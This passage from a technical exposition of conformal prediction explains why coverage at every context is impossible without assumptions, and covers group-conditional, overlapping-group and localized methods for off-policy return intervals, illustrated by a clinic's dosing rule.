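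Records collected under the behaviour policy would reveal the alteration only if they included a patient from E, and the probability of that is again at most nε. A rule that is valid at every context under the target policy must therefore include y with probability at least 1 − α − nε, as before. Knowing the policies helps in calculating the weights but gives no information about the outcomes of patients unlike any in the records.

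### Starting states that recur

The proof requires regions of arbitrarily small probability. The theorem does not apply to a context that has positive probability by itself, called an *atom*, because the clinic can expect to see it repeatedly. Vovk describes the obvious solution of ignoring all episodes with other contexts and applying conformal prediction to the rest. The remaining episodes are exchangeable with a new one from the same context, so the usual ranking argument gives 90 percent coverage for that context.

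The simulated shop of Foffano and colleagues, for example, has eleven possible starting stocks. If 999 calibration episodes were spread evenly across them, each starting stock would have about 91 episodes, and a finite 90 percent interval needs only nine episodes when the weights are equal.

A clinic's records are also discrete, since staff round ages to years and readings to a decimal place. This helps little when there are many features, because each exact combination is rare. For a context with probability p, the fourth step of the proof still gives a bound of 1 − α − np. With 999 episodes and returns between 0 and 100, the expected interval length is at least 89.9 at a context shared by one patient in a million, and at least about 80 at one shared by one in ten thousand. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention a 2024 paper by Duchi and co-authors that extends the impossibility result to such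 nearly continuous contexts.

In some populations, only some starting states repeat. Suppose 70 percent of episodes start from one of a few standard states and the other 30 percent start from states that never repeat. If returns are unbounded, a rule with 90 percent coverage at every starting state gives an infinite set in at least 27 percent of episodes (0.9 times 30 percent).

Recurring states are less useful when the policy changes. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a certain context, the doctors gave such patients the higher dose 1 percent of the time, and the new rule always gives it. The clinic has plenty of records of the context but hardly any in which these patients received the higher dose. We can repeat the proof, this time altering only what happens after the higher dose in this context. The chance that a record shows this change is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, so with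 999 records the expected interval length is again at least about 80 out of 100. Off-policy prediction therefore requires the same state to recur together with the actions the new policy would take.

### Asking only for groups above a minimum size

Coverage at every context may be more than anyone needs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients what range of outcomes to expect. The doctor might accept poor intervals for a few very rare kinds of patient, as long as no sizeable group gets them.

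Barber and colleagues therefore choose a minimum size δ and require

P(Y ∈ C(X) given X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α

for every distribution and every set of contexts G with probability at least δ. With δ = 1 this is marginal coverage, and as δ shrinks to zero it approaches coverage at every context. Nobody has to name the groups in advance. The requirement includes any group of sufficient size that someone might later pick out, however oddly defined.

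There is a simple way to satisfy it, which is to run an ordinary conformal method with miss rate αδ instead of α. For any group G with probability at least δ,

P(miss given X ∈ G) = P(miss and X ∈ G) / P(X ∈ G) ≤ αδ/δ = α.

This is the α/p ceiling from the previous section with a smaller budget of misses.

Guaranteeing coverage for every sufficiently large group makes everybody's interval wider. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, every group containing at least a twentieth of the patients should have 90 percent coverage. This requires an overall miss rate of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or marginal coverage of 99.5 percent. With equal weights, a finite interval at this level needs at least 199 calibration episodes, compared with nine for 90 percent marginal coverage, and with exactly 199 the threshold is the largest calibration score. If the model's errors are normally distributed, the half-width rises about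 70 percent, from 1.645 to 2.81 standard deviations.

For the patient with a predicted 260 days, the 90 percent interval ran from 215 to 305. If the errors are normal, the 99.5 percent interval runs from about 183 to 337. Its lower end is below the clinic's safety limit of 200 days, so the clinic could no longer use the interval to argue that the new rule is safe for this patient.

Uneven weights make infinite intervals more common. With context-only weights, an interval is now infinite when the new episode's weight exceeds 1/199 of the sum of the calibration weights, rather than 1/9. In the earlier example with 950 weights of 0.1 and 50 of 18.1, this lowers the limit from 111 to about 5. Every new episode with weight 18.1 would then get an infinite interval, and about 90 percent of new episodes under the target policy have that weight.

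If the weights are estimated, the bound on a group's miss rate becomes (αδ + Δ_w)/δ = α + Δ_w/δ. The stricter level αδ does not reduce Δ_w. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a weight error of 0.01 allows a miss rate of up to 30 percent in a group of the minimum size.

### Why nothing much better exists

Raising the level for everyone is a crude solution, and one would expect a cleverer method to widen the intervals only where returns are hard to predict. The main theorem of Barber and colleagues excludes this when no context has positive probability. Let L(1 − t) be the shortest average length that anyone could achieve with marginal coverage 1 − t while knowing the distribution exactly. Any rule that satisfies the requirement for all groups of size δ has

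average length ≥ the smallest value over c in [0, 1] of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ).

At c = 1 the expression is L(1 − αδ), the length of the best possible interval with 99.5 percent marginal coverage in the example. For smaller values of c, the rule computes a set with an even higher marginal coverage, 1 − cαδ, and replaces it with the empty set in a random fraction of cases. At c = 0 this is the rule that ignores the records.

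When α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the noise is normal with the same standard deviation for everyone, the smallest value occurs at c = 1, so the average half-width must be at least 2.81 standard deviations. Split conformal prediction at the 99.5 percent level comes close to this bound when the model is accurate and there are many records, so the crude solution is essentially the best one in this case.

The reason is a lemma. If a rule covers at least 90 percent of returns in every set of *contexts* that has probability at least δ, then it also does so in every set of *context-return pairs* that has probability at least δ. To see why, we can draw a list of a billion episodes from P and treat it as the entire population. Each context occurs only once in the list, so choosing episodes by their returns amounts to choosing a set of contexts, and the requirement applies to that set. If the clinic draws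 999 records and one new patient from the list, the chance of drawing any episode twice is about 0.05 percent, and without repeats the clinic cannot distinguish these draws from draws from P.

The lemma applies to the 5 percent of episodes whose returns lie furthest from the model's prediction. A 90 percent interval is supposed to leave these episodes out, but the lemma requires the rule to cover at least 90 percent of them. More generally, if C(x) hardly varies from one set of records to another, it can miss at most 0.5 percent of returns overall. If it missed more, we could form a set of pairs that contains all the misses and has probability 0.05 (or slightly more, if the misses alone exceed that). More than 10 percent of the pairs in this set would then be misses, which contradicts the lemma.

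The bound also applies where only some patients need wider intervals. In the earlier example with stable and volatile patients, separate intervals with 90 percent coverage in each group have an average half-width of about 23 days. If the contexts also include continuous measurements, the theorem applies, and a rule with 90 percent coverage in every group containing at least 5 percent of patients needs an average half-width of at least 38 days. The extra 15 days guard against low coverage in other groups that might exist, even though the noise in this population depends only on whether a patient is stable or volatile.

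A clinic might instead ask for 90 percent coverage at the contexts of *most* patients, say all but 0.5 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise to show that this version is essentially equivalent. If coverage fails for at most 0.5 percent of patients, those patients make up at most a tenth of any group containing 5 percent of all patients. They add at most 10 percentage points to the group's miss rate, and ordinary misses add at most another 10, so the group's coverage is at least 80 percent. With α = 0.2, the theorem of Barber and colleagues then gives an average half-width of at least about 2.5 standard deviations for normal noise.

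### Short intervals encourage uneven coverage

If the clinic gives up on group coverage and asks only for marginal coverage, it will probably want the shortest intervals that achieve this. Tibshirani and colleagues find that, among all methods with marginal coverage for exchangeable data, conformal prediction gives the smallest average set when its score is 1/p(y given x), the inverse of the true density of the return given the context. Nobody knows this density in practice, but the result provides a benchmark.

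With unlimited data, this score keeps every return whose density exceeds a common cutoff. In the example with stable and volatile patients, its intervals cover about 94.5 percent of the stable patients' returns and only 50 percent of the volatile patients' returns. Their average half-width is about 21 days, compared with 23 days for intervals that cover both groups equally. Covering one more volatile patient takes more width than covering one more stable patient, so minimising average width at 90 percent overall coverage leaves more of the misses among volatile patients, even when the distribution is known perfectly. A clinic that compares methods by average interval length at a fixed marginal coverage, as many papers do, may therefore favour the method with the lowest coverage for its most volatile patients.

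### What the theorem leaves open

The impossibility results depend on requiring coverage for every distribution and for every context (or every group above a certain size). Weakening either requirement can make useful intervals possible.

One option is to name the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues show that this works as long as the family of groups is not too rich for the amount of data. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more general condition that also gets around part of the impossibility result:

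E[h(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the interval covers the return and 0 otherwise. If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the condition means that coverage in that group is exactly 1 − α. Other choices of h give contexts graded weights, for instance with the most weight on patients similar to a particular one. The functions have to come from a limited family, since requiring the condition for every possible h would bring back coverage at every context.

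The other option is to assume something about the distribution. In the textbook linear model, the return is a linear function of the features plus normal noise with the same variance for everyone. The standard prediction interval for this model, which Tibshirani and colleagues use as an example, has exactly 90 percent coverage at every context, even with a finite number of records. The theorem does not apply here because its proof makes all the returns in a tiny region jump to y, which cannot happen if returns follow one linear function everywhere. The shared function also means that patients elsewhere provide information about patients the clinic has never seen. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee at each context no longer holds.

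Smoothness is a weaker assumption, which says that similar patients have similar distributions of returns. Lei and Wasserman use conditions like this to construct intervals whose coverage approaches the target at every context as the number of records grows. This doesn't contradict their impossibility result, which applies to a fixed number of records. Enough records will bring coverage close to 90 percent everywhere for any one smooth distribution, but no single number is enough for all distributions. A clinic that relies on such a result still has to judge whether it has enough records.

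Barber and colleagues also ask whether a method could protect small groups when the distribution is well behaved and fall back to marginal coverage when it is not, without the clinic having to know which case applies. They leave this question open.

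## Separate guarantees for named groups

If a clinic chooses its groups before looking at the calibration data, it can guarantee 90 percent coverage in each one without assuming anything about how returns depend on contexts. The easiest case is groups that do not overlap, such as patients under 50, from 50 to 70 and over 70. Here the clinic calibrates each group using only that group's data.

1. Sort the calibration episodes into groups by their contexts.
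2. In each group G, which has n_G episodes, take the ⌈(n_G+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold q_G.
3. For a new patient in G, build the interval with q_G instead of the common threshold q.

Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction, after the painter of separate coloured rectangles. The model and the score can stay the same for everybody. The proof takes two lines:

- Given that the new patient and exactly n_G calibration patients belong to G, their n_G + 1 scores are exchangeable, so the new score is at most q_G with probability at least 1 − α.
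- Averaging over the possible values of n_G gives P(Y ∈ C(X) given X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α.

The first line is the usual ranking argument, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) states as a lemma about quantiles. The argument for one group doesn't depend on the others, so the guarantee holds for every group.

### The two groups recalibrated

In the earlier example, using the same half-width of 21 days for all patients covered only 32.5 percent of returns in the volatile tenth. With a separate threshold for each group and plenty of data, the half-widths are 1.645 units (16 days) for stable patients and 8.22 units (82 days) for volatile ones.

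The average half-width rises only from 21 to 23 days, but the intervals become about a fifth narrower for stable patients and almost four times as wide for volatile patients.

Suppose the model predicts 260 days in range for a volatile patient. The common interval runs from 239 to 281 days, above the clinic's limit of 200. The recalibrated interval runs from 178 to 342, so the clinic can no longer treat the patient as safe. This is correct, because the patient has an 11.5 percent chance of ending the year below 200 days.

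Separate thresholds also protect against a change in group sizes. If 30 percent of the patients at a second clinic are volatile, the common interval covers only about 77 percent of that clinic's returns. The recalibrated intervals still cover 90 percent if the patients within each group are like those at the first clinic.

In another earlier example, a biased model predicted 30 days too many for a tenth of the patients. Calibrating that group separately with the absolute error restores its coverage, but the interval has to extend 43 days on both sides of the prediction, even though the prediction is known to be too high. Applying the double-quantile score of Foffano and colleagues within the group gives an interval from 46 to 14 days below the prediction. This interval is centred on the true mean and is less than half as wide.

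### How many episodes a group needs

Each group now needs at least nine equally weighted episodes for a finite 90 percent interval. With exactly nine, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores. If the errors are normal, the half-width then averages about 1.83 standard deviations, compared with 1.645 for a very large group. The double-quantile score needs at least 19 episodes per group because it calibrates each side at 95 percent.

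These numbers are small, but each yes-or-no feature the clinic uses to split its patients doubles the number of groups. If the 999 calibration episodes are spread evenly, six features leave about 16 episodes per group. Seven leave about eight, which is too few.

Uneven importance weights raise the requirement. In the earlier example with 950 weights of 0.1 and 50 of 18.1, if the weights depend only on the context, pooled calibration gives an infinite interval only when the new episode's weight exceeds 111. For a group with a tenth of the episodes and the same mix of weights, that limit falls to 11, because the group's 100 records have a total weight of only 100 and an effective sample size of about six. About 90 percent of the group's new episodes under the target policy have weight 18.1, so they get an infinite interval.

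### Groups under a new policy

Taufiq and colleagues handle a change of policy by running their weighted method separately in each group. In their proof, restricting the target distribution to one group multiplies the correct weights there by a constant. The constant cancels when the method divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so the original coverage theorem applies to the group unchanged.

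This argument assumes exact weights. With estimated weights, the guarantee for group G becomes 1 − α − Δ_G, where Δ_G is the weight error within the group after rescaling the estimated weights to average 1 there. Separate calibration can therefore correct for unequal noise and a biased model, but not for errors in the weights.

The groups should also depend only on what the clinic knows when the episode begins. If one group is the patients whose dose goes up in the third month, the clinic cannot tell at the first visit whether a new patient will belong to it, so it does not know which threshold to use. Under the new policy, this group may also contain healthier patients than it did before, if the doctors raised the dose only for patients who were doing badly and the new rule raises it on a schedule.

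One way around the first difficulty is to compute an interval for each possibility and take their union. Taufiq and colleagues tested this in their synthetic experiment by combining one interval for each of the four actions. Coverage was 96 percent for all three target policies, and the intervals were 14 to 17 percent longer than those from their own method. The union is not weighted by how often the target policy takes each action, so an action the policy rarely takes can still widen everyone's interval.

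Alternatively, the clinic can wait until the third month and predict the rest of the year from there, using everything known by then as the context. The two policies may lead to different mixes of patients at that point, so the weights must also account for the first three months.

### Coverage given the outcome

Taufiq and colleagues allow one exception to the rule that groups must depend only on what the clinic knows at the start. Their groups can depend on the return as well as the context, because the method tests each candidate return y separately, using the threshold for the group the episode would belong to if its return were y. The final set contains every candidate that passes.

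They applied this to the website-ranking data, with one group for each relevance score from 0 to 4. The table gives coverage among test cases with each true score.

| True score | Test cases | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 266 | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 293 | 52.6% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 228 | 77.2% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 320 | 85.2% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 3,893 | 95.0% | 92.8% |

With separate thresholds, the sets contain the rarer relevance scores far more often than the target requires. Taufiq and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cases, but their conformal score may be another reason. It adds up the estimated probabilities of all outcomes at least as likely as the candidate, so it reaches its maximum of 1 for the outcome that the model ranks last. If the model ranks relevance 1 last in more than about a tenth of the cases where it is the true outcome, the threshold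 for relevance 1 becomes 1, and every user's set contains it. Including the poor outcomes in every set gives them perfect coverage, but an operator cannot then use the sets to identify which users are at risk.

Coverage given the outcome does not imply coverage given the context. Suppose a tenth of patients have a 50 percent chance of a bad year, and everyone else has a 0.5 percent chance. A clinic predicts "bad" for the high-risk tenth and "good" for the rest. These predictions cover 92 percent of bad years and 95 percent of good ones, but only half of the high-risk patients.

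Conversely, coverage can hold in every context but fail for a group defined by its outcome. If every patient has a 5 percent chance of a bad year and the clinic always predicts "good", coverage is 95 percent in every context but zero among patients who have a bad year.

A patient deciding how far to trust an interval needs coverage given the context, while a regulator counting the bad years the clinic failed to anticipate needs coverage given the outcome. If the clinic puts all returns below the 200-day limit in one group, the predicted set contains the return for at least 90 percent of these violations, so at most 10 percent can happen to patients whose whole set was above the limit.

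### Starting states and users as groups

When there are few possible starting states, each can be its own group. Foffano and colleagues come close to this in their shop simulation, where the baseline method uses only the calibration episodes that began with the same stock. It applies estimated importance weights to the returns from those episodes and computes the 5th and 95th percentiles. It then resamples the data to get a confidence interval around each percentile, and uses the midpoints of these two intervals as the ends of the prediction interval.

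As the two policies diverged, the baseline's intervals became too short and off-centre, which is why its coverage fell so quickly.

Part of the reason is that the baseline doesn't account for the new episode, whereas conformal prediction does so with its "+1". Ignoring the resampling, percentiles from 91 equally weighted returns would cover a new return about 89 percent of the time, so the omission hardly matters with that many returns. With nine returns, coverage would be only 80 percent. Uneven weights can reduce 91 episodes to an effective sample size of nine or fewer, which probably explains much of the drop.

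Foffano and colleagues suggest conformalizing the baseline. The clinic or shop would still restrict the data to one starting state, but would put the new episode's weight at infinity to compute the upper end and at minus infinity to compute the lower end. With exact weights, coverage would then be at least 90 percent from every starting state. When the effective sample is too small, the method would return an infinite interval instead of one that is too short.

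A single user can also be a group. The video service in the earlier example, with 100 episodes per user, could use each user's 91st smallest score as that user's threshold. This assumes that the user's past and future episodes are exchangeable, which is doubtful if tastes change or if past recommendations affect what the user does next. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) extends coverage bounds for a chosen family of groups to data that are not exchangeable, but these bounds rely on other assumptions.

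New users have no episodes of their own to calibrate on. The data are hierarchical, because the service draws users from a population and then observes several episodes from each. Episodes from one user resemble each other, so 100,000 episodes from 1,000 users are not 100,000 independent observations about new users. A simple remedy is to pick one episode at random from each user. The 1,000 scores are then exchangeable with the score of a random episode from a new user, so the usual threshold covers that score with probability at least 90 percent.

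This is still an average over new users, and some of them may have far lower coverage. The service can ask for more by calibrating on whole users:

1. For each existing user, find the 90th smallest of the 100 scores. An interval rule with this threshold would have covered 90 of that user's episodes.
2. Sort these 1,000 personal thresholds and use the 901st smallest for every new user.

A new user's personal threshold is exchangeable with the others, so with probability at least 90 percent, the intervals will contain at least 90 of the new user's first 100 returns, as long as the policy stays the same. This stronger guarantee can require much wider intervals. If a tenth of users are volatile and the guarantee must hold for 95 percent of new users, everyone's interval has to be about as wide as a typical volatile user needs, which is nearly five times the width that stable users need.

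### Groups that overlap

A 71-year-old woman with weak kidneys belongs to at least three groups that a clinic might care about. The clinic could calibrate separately for every combination of sex, age and kidney function, but that approach is subject to the data limits described above.

Barber and colleagues propose a method that leaves the groups as they are. The clinic chooses a minimum size δ and a family of groups, which must include the whole population.

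1. Keep each group that has enough calibration episodes. The cutoff is somewhat below δn, so that groups of the minimum size rarely fail it by chance. With n = 999 and δ = 0.05, the cutoff is 24 episodes, compared with an expected 50 for a group of the minimum size.
2. Compute a threshold for each of these groups, at a level slightly above 90 percent to allow for the groups that the first step wrongly drops.
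3. For a new patient, use the largest threshold among all the groups to which the patient belongs.

Each patient's threshold is then at least as large as any of their groups requires, so coverage is at least 90 percent in every group of size δ or more.

Taking the largest threshold makes the intervals conservative. In the example with stable and volatile patients, the stable patients also belong to the whole population, whose threshold is 21 days, so they get 21 days even though 16 would be enough. The volatile patients still get 82 days. The average half-width rises from 23 to 27 days, and overall coverage is about 96 percent.

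The coverage guarantee holds for any family of groups, but the intervals may be too long to be useful, depending on the family's *VC dimension*. This measures how freely the groups can pick out individual patients. It is the size of the largest set of patients that the family can *shatter*, meaning that for every subset of the set, some group contains that subset and none of the set's other patients.

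Groups of the form "everyone older than a" have VC dimension 1, because any such group that contains a 50-year-old also contains every 70-year-old. When patients are described by d numerical features, balls, which are groups of the form "everyone within distance r of point c", have VC dimension d + 1.

Barber and colleagues prove a result in each direction:

- If the dimension is at least 2n + 2, in a version of the definition that requires almost every set of that size to be shattered, restricting the groups does not help. The lower bound on average length is the same as for all groups of size δ. (This result assumes that the guarantee holds for all exchangeable data and not only for independent draws.)
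- If the dimension is at most a constant times δn/(log n)², the intervals are close to those that the same construction would give if the clinic knew the true distribution of the model's errors.

They do not give a value for the constant, so the second condition is only a rough guide. With δ = 0.05, the ratio δn/(log n)² is about 1 for 999 episodes and about 38 for 100,000. Balls in ten features have dimension 11, which suggests that the clinic has far too few records but that a large hospital network might have enough. Computing the largest threshold over infinitely many balls may also be infeasible, and Barber and colleagues leave that problem open.

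### Quantile regression over groups

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid taking the largest threshold. They give each group G a number β_G and set a patient's threshold to the sum over the patient's groups:

g(x) = Σ β_G · 1{x ∈ G}.

If the groups are "everyone", "over 70" and "weak kidneys", a 71-year-old with weak kidneys gets the sum of the three groups' numbers. The numbers can be negative, so belonging to a group can also narrow the interval.

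The method chooses them by quantile regression, which minimizes the *pinball loss*. For a score S and threshold g, the loss is (1 − α)(S − g) if S is at or above g, and α(g − S) if it is below. At α = 0.1, each unit of distance adds 0.9 to the loss for a score above the threshold and 0.1 for a score below. With a single threshold for everyone, the total loss is smallest when nine times as many scores lie below the threshold as above it, so the threshold is the 90th percentile of the scores.

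To decide whether a candidate return y belongs in a new patient's interval, the method takes four steps.

1. Compute the score S that the new patient would have if the return were y.
2. Add this imagined episode to the n calibration episodes.
3. Find the numbers β_G that minimize the total pinball loss over all n + 1 episodes.
4. Include y if S is at most the fitted threshold g(x).

In principle this requires fitting a new regression for every value of y, but Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the interval without trying them all. If the only group is "everyone", the result is ordinary split conformal prediction.

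Raising β_G slightly raises the threshold by the same amount for every member of G. Per unit, this adds 0.1 to the loss for each member whose score is below the threshold and subtracts 0.9 for each member whose score is above it. At the minimum, no small change can reduce the loss, so the increases and decreases must balance. Apart from scores exactly on the threshold, 90 percent of the group's members are then below it, and this holds for all groups at once, including overlapping ones. When y is the true return, the new patient's episode is one of n + 1 exchangeable episodes, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the covered members.

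If k is the number of groups and the scores have a continuous distribution in each context, the theorem gives

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) given X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + k / ((n + 1)·P(X ∈ G)).

The upper limit allows for scores exactly on the threshold. With 999 episodes and ten groups, coverage in a group containing a fifth of the patients is between 90 and 95 percent. For a group containing a twentieth, the upper limit exceeds 100 percent, so it provides no information. A randomized version of the method has exactly 90 percent coverage in every group.

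Gibbs and colleagues illustrate the guarantee on simulated data with one feature between 0 and 5. The groups are all the intervals whose ends are multiples of 0.5, and their method has the right coverage in each, while split conformal prediction does not. All 55 intervals are unions of the same ten short ones, so Mondrian calibration on those ten would also have worked. Their other simulation is a better test of overlap, because each feature defines a group that cuts across all the others. There they compare their method with ordinary quantile regression, which leaves out the imagined episode. Ordinary regression noticeably under-covered once there was one group for every 10 or 20 calibration episodes, while coverage stayed close to the target when the imagined episode was included.

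Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, nevertheless makes a case for the ordinary version. It needs only one regression, and the resulting threshold function is the same for every future patient. He proves a bound for the particular calibration set that the clinic has. With high probability over the draw of that set, the miss rate in every one of k groups is at most

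α + c·[ √( (α/P(G)) · (k log n + t)/n ) + (k log n + t)/(n·P(G)) ],

where P(G) is the group's share of patients, c is an unspecified constant, and a larger t makes the bound more likely to hold. Earlier work by Jung and co-authors had an error that shrank with the fourth root of n, so halving it took about 16 times as many records. With the square root, it takes about four times as many.

The bound is still loose for a small clinic. With ten groups and a 95 percent chance that the bound holds, the expression in square brackets for a group containing a fifth of the patients is about 0.57 at n = 999 and 0.03 at n = 100,000. Duchi acknowledges that the guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues can be much sharper. But their guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and he notes that methods that refit for each new episode cannot in general guarantee good coverage for one particular calibration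 set.

Both theorems assume that, within each context, new episodes follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Gibbs and colleagues cover certain changes in the mix of patients, but a new dosing rule changes the outcomes of patients with the same context. The balancing argument suggests adapting their method by multiplying each episode's pinball loss, including the imagined episode's, by its importance weight. The covered episodes in each group then have at least 90 percent of the group's weight. Given the set of n + 1 episodes, the chance that a particular one is the new one is proportional to its weight, so the lower bound on coverage still holds when the weights are exact.

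### Groups that nobody named

The main objection to all these methods is that the harm may fall on an unlisted group. The α/p ceiling applies within each named group as it does in the whole population. If coverage is 90 percent among patients over 70, the intervals could still miss every return for a tenth of those patients.

A 90 percent guarantee for each of several overlapping groups does not guarantee 90 percent coverage where they overlap. Suppose half the patients are women, half are over 70, and sex and age are independent. Coverage could be 80 percent for older women and younger men, and 100 percent for younger women and older men. Coverage would then be exactly 90 percent for women, for men, for older patients and for younger patients.

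The audit of Alzheimer's forecasts by Zhong and co-authors suggests that this matters in practice. A clinic that had named only the usual demographic groups could have missed the low coverage among patients at high genetic or clinical risk.

Naming more groups means fitting more numbers. With ten yes-or-no features, a threshold that adds one number per feature to a common baseline has 11 numbers to fit. Protecting every combination of two features takes 56, and protecting every combination of all ten takes 1,024. Gibbs and colleagues point out that once there are at least n + 1 independent numbers, where n is the number of calibration episodes, the regression can fit every score exactly, and the method returns the whole number line for everyone. A clinic with 999 calibration episodes would reach that point at 1,000 numbers, before it had protected all the combinations.

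The intervals widen well before this limit. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) compares several methods for data whose distribution has shifted, and reports that the sets from the method of Gibbs and colleagues were "significantly larger than optimal" in practice. It attributes this partly to the method's guarantee, which is stronger than those of the other methods. Even so, the intervals can be too wide for an operator to act on.

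A clinic can also use its data to choose the groups. It could search the records used to fit the model for kinds of patient with unusually large errors, preferably measured on episodes held out from fitting, and add those groups to the list before looking at the calibration data. The guarantee still holds because the list is fixed before calibration. If the clinic searched the calibration data instead, it would be choosing groups for their unusual scores, and those scores would no longer be exchangeable with a new patient's. The clinic can only find groups that the recorded features describe. If frail patients have volatile returns but nobody recorded frailty, the clinic cannot give them their own threshold.

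## Intervals that adapt to nearby starting states

A clinic that cannot name every group at risk could instead give each patient an interval built for that patient's own context. But varying the width with the context does not guarantee 90 percent coverage in each context. An interval can be much wider for volatile patients than for stable ones and still miss the volatile patients' returns far too often. A varying width is also not always necessary. If the model's errors had the same distribution everywhere, even the constant-width interval of Gan and co-authors would cover 90 percent of returns from every starting state.

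### Conformalized quantile regression

The most common way to vary the width is conformalized quantile regression, which Romano and co-authors introduced in 2019. It applies split conformal prediction to the quantile-based score from the earlier sections. The interval for a patient with context x runs from q_lo(x) − q to q_hi(x) + q, where q_lo(x) and q_hi(x) are the model's estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles of the return and q is the usual threshold. Returns inside the fitted band have negative scores, so q can be negative.

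If the fitted bands are too narrow on average, q is positive and widens every interval by the same number of days. If they are too wide, q is negative and narrows them. The coverage proof uses the ranking argument from split conformal prediction, so the finite-sample guarantee is still marginal. Coverage in a particular context depends on how accurate the fitted quantiles are there.

In the earlier example with stable and volatile patients, exact quantiles would make q zero and give both groups 90 percent coverage. Suppose instead that the model estimates the quantiles correctly for stable patients but halves the spread of returns for volatile ones. With unlimited calibration data, q is about 2 days, giving half-widths of 18 days for stable patients and 43 for volatile patients. The intervals adapt, but they cover 93 percent of the stable patients' returns and only 61 percent of the volatile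 patients'.

*Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) gives a simulated example of the same problem. The noise shrinks steadily as the single feature moves away from the centre of its range, then jumps near both ends to twice its level at the centre. A neural network trained on 2,000 episodes estimated the quantiles poorly at the ends, so the scores remained uneven there.

### Coverage in each context, in the limit

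Taufiq and colleagues use this score for off-policy prediction, and their Proposition 4.3 gives conditions under which it achieves more than average coverage. As the numbers of training and calibration episodes both grow without limit, the probability that a new patient's context has coverage below 1 − α − t goes to zero, for every t > 0. At α = 0.1, for example, the share of patients with less than 89 percent coverage would shrink towards nothing. The result is for continuous returns and makes three assumptions:

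- The average absolute error of the estimated importance weights goes to zero.
- Near the true lower and upper quantiles, the density of the return under the target policy stays between two positive constants, which are the same for all contexts. A small error in a quantile then changes coverage only slightly.
- The estimated quantiles converge, on average over contexts, to the true quantiles of the return under the target policy.

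Taufiq and colleagues call the last assumption "rather strong", because the clinic has only seen returns under the behaviour policy. The clinic could fit the quantiles with a pinball loss that uses the importance weights, but this works only if the weights are accurate. Lei and Candès proved a "doubly robust" result for a related problem in 2021, where either accurate weights or accurate quantiles are enough. Here, the quantiles can't make up for inaccurate weights, because they would be fitted with those same weights.

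The experiments in the same paper violate this assumption when the policies differ, because they fit the quantiles to returns under the behaviour policy. More data would not correct that. Suppose every patient's returns have a standard deviation of 10 days, and the new rule lowers returns by 20 days for a tenth of patients and changes nothing for the rest. Even with exact weights, exact quantiles for the behaviour policy and unlimited data, the intervals cover 95 percent of the unaffected patients' returns but less than half of the affected patients'. Nearly all of the affected patients' misses fall below the interval, which is the unsafe side.

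When the assumptions do hold, the proposition still gives no number of records at which coverage is close to 90 percent.

### Calibrating on similar patients

The clinic can also keep the same score and calibrate each patient's interval mainly on similar patients. This requires a *kernel* H(x, x′), a function that is large when two contexts are close. A box kernel equals 1 if the contexts are within a distance h, called the *bandwidth*, and 0 otherwise, while a Gaussian kernel decreases smoothly with distance.

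The obvious procedure is to weight each calibration episode by H(Xᵢ, x), assign the new patient's own weight to a score of infinity, and use the weighted 90 percent quantile of the scores as the threshold. This is the same weighted quantile as for a change of policy, except that the weights are based on closeness instead of the policy ratio.

However, Guan proves that even the procedure's average coverage can be arbitrarily low. In one version of the counterexample, 31 percent of patients belong to a central type whose returns the model predicts perfectly. The others are divided equally among 20 outlying types, each close to the central type but not to the other outlying types. Nine tenths of an outlying patient's neighbours are then central patients with zero error. The 90th percentile of the neighbours' errors is therefore close to zero, so the interval misses almost every outlying patient,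 and overall coverage is about 31 percent.

Hore and Barber (2023) explain in *Conformal prediction with local weights* that the threshold is valid for a patient drawn at random from the new patient's neighbourhood, but not necessarily for the new patient.

Guan restores average coverage by changing the level of the quantile. For each candidate return y, the method works as follows.

1. Add the imagined episode (x, y) to the n calibration episodes.
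2. For a trial level ℓ, give each of the n + 1 episodes its own threshold, which is the ℓ quantile of the scores weighted around that episode's context.
3. Find the smallest ℓ at which at least 90 percent of the episodes have scores at or below their own thresholds.
4. Include y if the new patient's score is at or below the new patient's threshold at that level.

The second and third steps treat all n + 1 episodes alike, so the new one has at least a 90 percent chance of being covered. Guan also gives a fast algorithm that avoids repeating the calculation for every y. In the counterexample, the correction raises the level from 90 to about 98.6 percent. Coverage is then 100 percent for central patients and about 86 percent for outlying patients, averaging 90 percent. The method guarantees coverage at individual contexts only under further assumptions, such as smoothness.

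One of Guan's simulations used 1,000 calibration episodes, a 95 percent target and noise that grew with distance from the centre of the data. At the smallest bandwidth, 29 percent of the intervals were infinite. Overall coverage was 94 percent, so the finite intervals covered only about 92 percent of their returns. With a bandwidth chosen automatically, 1 percent of intervals were infinite, and the finite ones were on average 26 percent shorter than those from ordinary split conformal prediction. When the noise was the same everywhere, localization brought no gain. On four real datasets, it hardly changed the average length of intervals that already used the quantile-based score.

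Guan says that whether the infinite intervals are bad depends on the task. They could be useful for the clinic, since they identify patients who are unlike anyone in the records.

### Drawing the centre at random

Hore and Barber change where the kernel is centred, and this gives an exact local guarantee.

1. Draw a random point x̃ near the patient's context x, using the kernel as the probability density.
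2. Weight each calibration episode by H(Xᵢ, x̃) and the new patient by H(x, x̃).
3. Take the weighted 90 percent quantile of the scores, with the new patient's share at infinity.
4. Build the interval around the model's prediction for x, not for x̃.

For any distribution of episodes, and with the same treatment as in the records, the result satisfies

P(Y ∈ C(X) given X̃ = x̃) ≥ 1 − α

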